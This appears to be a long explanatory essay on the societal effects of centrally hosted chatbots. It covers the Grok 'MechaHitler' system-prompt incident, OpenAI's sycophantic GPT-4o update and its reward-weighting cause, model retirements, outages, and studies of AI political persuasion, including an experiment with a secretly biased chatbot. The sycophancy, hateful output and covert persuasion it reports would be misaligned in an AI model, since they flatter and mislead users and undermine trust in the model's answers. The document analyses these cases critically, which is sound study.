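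An operator can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights, by editing the *system prompt*, the instructions it places at the start of every conversation. Late on July 7, 2025, an update at Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally brought back some old instructions for Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on X. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began praising Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI said its engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions.

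Changing a default setting can also affect many users at once. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning its programming tool Claude Code does before it acts, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains.

### How long a profession takes to change

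A widely quoted figure for medicine is that new evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, trace it to an article that Balas and Boren published in 2000. The 17 years was an average from earlier studies, which covered different specialties and disagreed about what counts as reaching practice. Balas and Boren also did their own analysis of nine clinical areas. They found that use of a new finding grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so the time until doctors used it in half of cases was

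50 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 15.6 years

The evidence took 6.3 of those years to get into reviews and textbooks and another 9.3 to get from there into practice.

Thomson and her coauthors want researchers to stop quoting the 17-year figure. They object that the evidence predates smartphones and social media, and that nobody has established how fast medicine ought to change. More recent studies haven't settled how long the delay is. *So what?* cites Khan and colleagues, who studied five cancer-control practices and found delays of 13 to 21 years, with an average of 15. But *Surgical implementation gap*, which examined how trials affected surgery in England, found no simple time lag. When surgeons didn't adopt a trial's result, they often had plausible reasons, such as conflicting evidence from other trials. In *Does It Really Take 17 Years*, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) published a plan to measure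 the delay again.

Even if the old figure is roughly right, it isn't directly comparable to the length of a software rollout. The period it measures starts when a landmark study appears and includes years in which other researchers assess the finding, whereas a rollout starts after the company has finished its tests. The 9.3 years from textbook to practice is a fairer comparison, and it is still about 1,700 times as long as a two-day rollout.

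Some of medicine's slowness is useful. Thomson and her coauthors point out that new evidence reached practice unusually fast during the COVID-19 pandemic, but so did unproven cures such as ivermectin. A bad idea usually spreads through medicine only if a great many doctors accept it, and any of them may refuse, whereas a bad chatbot update can reach every user once it gets past one company's tests.

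### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed those tests despite a serious fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several *reward signals* that score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. Each signal has its own weight in the total score. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

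An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.95. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.75. If quality counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.74, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

The new version didn't just pay compliments. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

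The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update.

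A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. More testers reduce random error, but this test counted signs of approval, which flattery tends to win. The company already had a written rule that applied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's document on how its models should behave has an entire section on sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

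The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days, and it ran with the altered prompt for the last two. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI doesn't estimate in either of its accounts how many of them received bad advice or acted on it.

OpenAI called the decision to release the update "the wrong call." It promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. The company also said that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

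### Replacing a model people were attached to

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Willison noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it got GPT-5. Users could still read their old GPT-4o chats but had to continue them with GPT-5.

Many people objected, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he also said the software that chooses between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber." Some of the early complaints may therefore have been about a fault that engineers soon fixed.

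Others were about losing something like a colleague or a friend. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days in August. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal "a huge blow." Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts that had chosen to join a protest, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

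The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace an older one for its users. Someone who has spent a year learning what a model does well may have to start again with its replacement.

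OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had made its newer models warmer in response to the earlier complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage refers to the 900 million people who then used ChatGPT every week, about 900,000 people still chose GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

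When a family doctor retires, the patients of one practice have to find someone else. OpenAI made one decision that, on one day, ended or changed what a very large number of users saw as a working relationship or friendship.

### Small rates and large numbers

Percentages like 0.1% sound negligible, but the number of people affected is

users × rate

A doctor who handles 100,000 visits in a career would probably never see a problem that occurs once in a million visits. If a chatbot's fault affects one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users, it affects 1,200 people every week.

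In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. It gave only percentages. The Australian Psychological Society multiplied two of them by ChatGPT's user total, which was over 800 million, and the same calculation works for the third:

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
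|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

These figures are not evidence that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. As OpenAI points out, some people in every society have these symptoms, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will include some of them. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in crisis. It may have helped some of them and harmed others, and researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting conversations. To find out, they would need to compare users with similar people who don't use a chatbot, or randomly assign people different versions and compare the results.

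The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI's system can't catch enough real cases without raising some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 as suicidal, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. It presumably also misses people who don't put their intentions into words.

The company does control how the model responds. If 1% of the 1.2 million people received a harmful reply in a given week, that would be 12,000 people. OpenAI estimates that its latest update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in suicide-related conversations by 65%, which would reduce the 12,000 to 4,200. The 1% is only an assumption. OpenAI published a failure rate of 9% for its new model on a test of suicide-related conversations, but it chose especially difficult ones, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

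When a doctor gets slightly better at talking to suicidal patients, that doctor's patients benefit, but a change to a model's weights that makes the same improvement can help thousands of people in the first week.

### One update, many failed requests

Users of a shared service can also lose it at the same time. On the night of June 9, 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. The restart conflicted with another networking program, and many servers lost all their routes to the network. OpenAI reported that at the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from developers' programs failed.

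The model was undamaged, but users couldn't reach enough of its replicas. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, so they had to reinstall the software on the affected servers. Full recovery came more than 15 hours after the failure began. OpenAI then turned off automatic daily updates on those machines.

Replicas protect well against the failure of any one machine, because the others can take over its work, but they don't protect against a mistake that operators copy to all the machines. Having several ways to reach a service can help. In November 2025, a network company's faulty configuration blocked ChatGPT's website for about three hours, but OpenAI (2025) reported that its iPhone and Android apps kept working.

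### How quickly operators fix a fault

Defenders of central hosting can reply that it spreads corrections as fast as mistakes. Once OpenAI decided to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it did so for all users in about a day, whereas nobody could get every doctor to drop a bad habit that quickly.

The reply is right about how long it takes to deploy a fix. But somebody first has to notice the fault and find its cause, and the whole process has taken anything from minutes to weeks:

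| Fault | Time until the operator fixed or withdrew it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT sends web traffic to too few servers (July 2026) | 40 minutes |
| Grok follows old instructions | 16 hours |
| Claude Code follows a limit on the length of its answers | 4 days |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | 5 days |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 15 days |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 34 days |

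The traffic problem, which OpenAI (2026) described in an incident report, was obvious because people couldn't load the page. Faults in the quality of a model's answers are much harder to notice. One of the Claude Code faults affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning from these sessions once, to save time, but a bug made it do so again at every later step, so Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated reviews, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause.

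The other two faults came from deliberate changes. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic removed it after broader tests showed a 3% drop in one measure of performance. The other change lowered the default level of reasoning, which Anthropic had expected to be a good tradeoff. Users could turn the setting back up, but most left it alone.

Anthropic had a similar experience the year before. According to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. "Within hours" is therefore realistic for faults that everyone can see but too optimistic for subtle ones, though even five weeks is short compared with nine years.

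Fast deployment can also undo a correction. On July 25, 2026, a bad configuration disrupted ChatGPT for about 50 minutes until engineers removed it. An hour and a half later, an automated system restored the bad configuration because a bug had kept the engineers' block from working (OpenAI, 2026).

A rollback also doesn't undo decisions people have already made because of the faulty model. Someone who quit a job on Saturday because a flattering chatbot called it a brave decision doesn't get the job back when the old model is restored on Tuesday.

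### Weights that nobody can recall

All these corrections depended on the operator controlling every copy of the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point about the GPT-4o update: "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back."

The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one must hear about the correction and choose to install it. Someone who has trained a modified version may have to repeat that training on the corrected one. For a model with as many modified versions as Alibaba's Qwen, a correction spreads more like new medical advice than like an update to ChatGPT, and some copies will never get it.

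The same independence protects users from bad updates. If the developer of an open model releases a sycophantic new version, existing copies stay as they were, and operators can wait to see how it performs for others. Many people use open models through a company that hosts them. That company can change or roll back the model for its own customers as quickly as OpenAI can, but has no control over anyone else's copies.

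Hosted models can offer some of this stability too. OpenAI sells developers access to dated versions of its models that stay fixed, so a developer can decide when to switch to a newer one, until OpenAI retires the old one. But Wu found that the latest dated version of GPT-4o was from November 2024, so it didn't include the changes that ChatGPT users had become used to in 2025.

After the retirement, some of those users called on OpenAI to release GPT-4o as open-source software, according to Dataconomy. A release would have let them keep the model permanently, but OpenAI could not have recalled or corrected the copies on other people's machines. Several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI name GPT-4o. If those claims turn out to be justified, OpenAI could still correct the models it hosts.

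## How far one system can shift many people's views and language

OpenAI can change how ChatGPT answers 1.2 billion people within a day or two, but it may not be able to change what they think. A message's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches, how much it moves each of them, how long the change lasts and whether it moves everyone the same way. In the simplest case, these four quantities multiply:

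net change = people reached × share who switch × share who stay switched × net direction

The net direction is 1 if the system pushes everyone toward the same side and 0 if it pushes half toward each side. Suppose a chatbot discusses an election with a million people, one in ten switches candidates, and a third of those changes last until election day. If the chatbot always favors the same candidate, that candidate gains about 33,000 supporters. If it favors one candidate in 55% of conversations and the other in 45%, the net gain is about 3,300.

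*Artificial Influence* (2023) raised early concerns about the reach of AI persuasion. It argued that opinions usually spread from person to person, but that a system that could persuade millions of people directly might change mass opinion quickly.

### A reply to each person

A television channel sends the same program to everyone, while a chatbot responds to what each user writes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor, who wanted to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised Taylor to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of City Council member Nithya Raman. A broadcaster couldn't have given this advice without knowing Taylor's goal, and a Pratt supporter might have received very different advice.

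Political campaigns have long tried to fit messages to their audience, a practice called *microtargeting*. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that this practice was limited because campaigns had to build profiles of voters and write a separate message for each group, and the voters couldn't reply. Language models make these limits much easier to overcome.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the conversation itself adds. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, chatted with a model that argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and then rated their agreement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final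 ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result contrasts with those of smaller studies.

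Models given personal information about a participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, did only 0.43 points better on average. This may be because people reveal the doubts that matter most to them during the conversation anyway.

### Persuasion by volume

The models shifted people's views by 9.4 points on average. Many small shifts can produce this average, so it doesn't mean that about one person in eleven changed sides.

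The way a company trains its model seems to affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, while Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a gain of only about 3.2 points from using a hundred times as much computing to train a model. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by using a second model to score at least 12 possible replies at each turn and pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. Anyone with a copy of a small open model could do something similar.

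The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Across instructions, each additional factual claim went with an increase of about 0.3 points.

The extra claims were often less reliable. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

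False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model told to produce many facts may run short of good ones.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with a model that tried to persuade them to support one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The effects were larger than researchers usually measure for video advertisements. In the American experiment, the model moved supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris toward the opposing candidate when it argued for that candidate. But the participants knew that the AI would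 try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results might not carry over to a real campaign.

Skilled human persuaders do no better than a model, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes, yet AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than AI. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different human groups.

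The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. People can deliberately produce only about 10 bits of information per second, so coaching would not let a debater keep up with the unrestricted model.

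Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. The accuracy of persuasive AI therefore depends mostly on its developers and operators.

### How much of the effect lasts

All these effects fade. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The two worked equally well, and both lost a little under half of their effect in five weeks.

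| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | over 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

In the longest of these follow-ups, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. So a single conversation six months before an election would probably have little influence on the result.

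A chatbot that people use every day could repeat its message, but the cumulative effect of repeated messages is hard to measure. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short partisan article or video clip can last up to a week. They concluded that detecting the cumulative effect of several articles or clips would require an experiment with an unrealistic number of participants.

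### Getting people to talk about politics

The main objection to drawing conclusions from these experiments is that the researchers paid people to take part and chose the subject. Outside an experiment, people have to want to discuss politics with a chatbot and continue long enough to hear its arguments. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes.

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Nearly all research on AI persuasion has measured only the second step, but the first may matter more, according to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one.

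Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to complete both steps. They spent $199.74 on Facebook-style advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations. With five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68. They assumed that it would raise support by five percentage points after a month, as in their survey experiment:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

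Offering people a dollar to talk reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company reduced it to $48. For comparison, the researchers estimated that a YouTube advertisement costs five cents per view and persuades 0.05% of viewers:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The cost comparison that makes the chatbot look cheaper depends on an assumption that heavily favors it. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the 1% figure for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the video would persuade 0.7% of viewers, at a cost of about $7 per person persuaded.

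Attracting enough people is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73, fewer than one in a hundred, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, a campaign would have to show the offer to 130 million people, half of all American adults, to get about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That many votes could decide a close election.

These costs apply to a campaign that has to find its own audience. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience and could change the chatbot's system prompt without buying advertisements.

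### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to change users' political views. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat.

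The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the payment had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

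The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Without these additions, even more people would never have seen basic income mentioned.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly

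0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who had more chances to hear the argument weren't more persuaded either. A passing mention probably has less force than a whole conversation. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical affected chat, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one.

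Participants who used the biased chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that biased its chatbot more strongly would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

The experiment could overstate or understate how much a real company's AI system would shift people's views. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, which should make them easier to persuade, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers changed only the model's instructions, whereas a real company could also train the model to be more persuasive.

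In a smaller test within the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favored social media in half of the participants' conversations. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.10 remained after three weeks. Slanted answers may therefore matter more when people raise the subject themselves. If so, a company could influence its users' opinions on health or products, which they often ask about, more than their political opinions.

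### Chatbots in the 2026 elections

Americans asked chatbots about the November 2026 midterm elections, but not very often until the end of the campaign. In a sample of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. That is about 25 conversations, so the percentage is very rough.

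Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of conversations about elections or voting had risen tenfold by Election Day, to more than 5%. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as elections for judges and ballot measures. A chatbot's advice could matter more in those contests, because voters know less about the options and fewer other sources compete for their attention.

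Claude's users may not be typical of the country. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in October said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Among all U.S. adults, that would be about 20 million people. McQue (2026) found in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates.

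These figures measure how many people asked and what they asked about. They can't show whether anyone voted differently as a result, because nobody randomly assigned voters to use a chatbot or go without one.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Chatbots can also influence people without anyone intending it. They use certain words more often than people do, and a user who reads those words every day may start to say them. People have little reason to resist picking up a word, whereas they might resist an argument about taxes. A model also pushes all its users' language in the same direction, because it tends to use the same words whatever they believe.

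*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences. Words that language models favor, such as "significant," became more common in both, though the effect on speech was only beginning to appear. Researchers at these conferences use AI more than most people do, so early signs are likely to appear among them, but the findings can't be assumed to hold for everyone else.

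*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) looks at spontaneous speech, in more than a million hours of recordings, to see whether people have adopted new words. A change in written abstracts doesn't show this, because a model may have written them, and a person giving a talk may be reading from a script that ChatGPT helped to write.

It treats ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a *natural experiment*, an event that changes people's circumstances at a known time but that researchers didn't arrange. If a word's use was steady before the release and rose afterwards, while similar words that ChatGPT doesn't favor stayed steady, the chatbot is a likely cause. The study found a measurable rise in the spontaneous use of words ChatGPT favors, and concludes that people internalize the model's word choices.

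This is stronger evidence than a simple rise over time, but weaker than a randomized experiment, because ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once and no comparable population went without it. The totals also don't show how each speaker learned a word. Some may have picked it up from ChatGPT and others from a colleague or a podcast. If some learned it from other people, the chatbot's influence extends to people who have never used it, but its direct effect on users is smaller than the total suggests.

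The practical importance of the change is also unclear. Somebody who starts saying "significant" instead of "important" hasn't necessarily changed their mind about anything.

### How similar the answers are

If different models give similar answers, people might come to think or write more alike even when they use competing products. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, the models' answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fall into just two groups.

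In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example in several ways, including labeling what each answer compared time to. They found that the answers did not fall into two groups.

Their second criticism is that *Artificial Hivemind* compares answers to the same request with a baseline of answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will nearly always have more in common with each other than with a paragraph about taxes, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that some additional similarity remained, but that much of what the earlier paper called uniformity came from answering the same request. They also made the answers more varied just by changing the instructions, although the earlier paper had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

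Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Different models do resemble each other in some ways, such as often making the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. But similar outputs don't necessarily make users more alike. A writer who asks for ten metaphors and rejects them all may end up writing something more original. To find out what usually happens, researchers need to have some people write with a model and others without, and compare how varied the two sets of texts are.

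### Rival chatbots and agreeable ones

Competition between providers limits how far any one of them can shift opinion. If 40% of the population uses one company's chatbot and it moves their average opinion by five points, the population's average moves by two points. If a competitor's chatbot has equally many users and moves their average opinion five points the other way, the population's average doesn't change.

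Competition protects people less if the providers share biases, or if most people use one product. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a provider can gain power even when every campaign has equal access to its model, because the provider decides which positions the model will argue for. It can therefore favor one side without speaking to voters itself.

Users can also change how a chatbot answers. Many services let them save standing instructions, so two people may get different answers to the same question. Many models also tend to agree with their users, and the GPT-4o update was an extreme case. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that such models confirm the political views people already hold.

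A chatbot that agrees with its users shifts their average opinion less, but it doesn't necessarily influence them less. If it moves half its users five points to the left and the other half five points to the right, the average stays the same, but the two groups end up ten points further apart. An election result might not change, but the users would find it harder to agree with each other.

People are also less persuaded by a chatbot they suspect of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It had less success with people the researchers had led to see it as politically biased. Once the public learns that a provider has favored one side, the provider's later attempts to persuade people may work less well.

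### Television and social media

Mass influence is much older than chatbots. Like Rosen's singers, politicians on television can reach millions with no extra effort. Each message usually has a small effect. Velez and colleagues note that their secret campaign had about as much effect as campaign advertisements have on voters' feelings about a candidate.

Economists compare media by their *persuasion rate*, the share of people who change their behavior because of a message, out of those who received it and wouldn't have acted that way otherwise:

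persuasion rate = (change in behavior ÷ change in exposure) ÷ (1 − share who would have done it anyway)

For example, suppose a new channel gains 10% of a town as viewers and a party's share of the vote rises from 40% to 40.5%. The persuasion rate is (0.005 ÷ 0.10) ÷ 0.60, or about 8%. A shift of half a percentage point across the town can therefore mean quite a strong effect on the viewers.

The result depends heavily on how many people received the message. *Blameocracy* (2025) applies the formula to a style of political rhetoric and gets a rate of 0.94% if everyone in an average county could have encountered it. If only a tenth could have, the rate is about 9.5%, which is still lower than an earlier estimate for Fox News. Television can evidently persuade many viewers without replying to them.

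Social media also lets influence spread from person to person. In an experiment on voting during the 2010 American elections, Facebook messages affected the friends of the people who saw them, and friends of those friends. A post can reach people who never looked for it, while a chatbot's answer usually reaches only the user who asked, unless they repeat it to somebody.

Once someone asks it a question, a chatbot can respond to their objections, which a broadcast or an ordinary post cannot do. Its answer is also private, so if it makes a false claim about a candidate to one voter, the candidate's supporters cannot hear the claim and reply, as they could if a television channel made it.

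Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could still catch a company that secretly favored one side, because the bias would have to appear in the chatbot's answers. An auditor could ask the same political questions every week and look for sudden changes. This would work best against a crude change to the instructions for all users. It would be less reliable if the chatbot used stored information about its users to give biased answers only to certain people, since an auditor with a new account might never see those answers.
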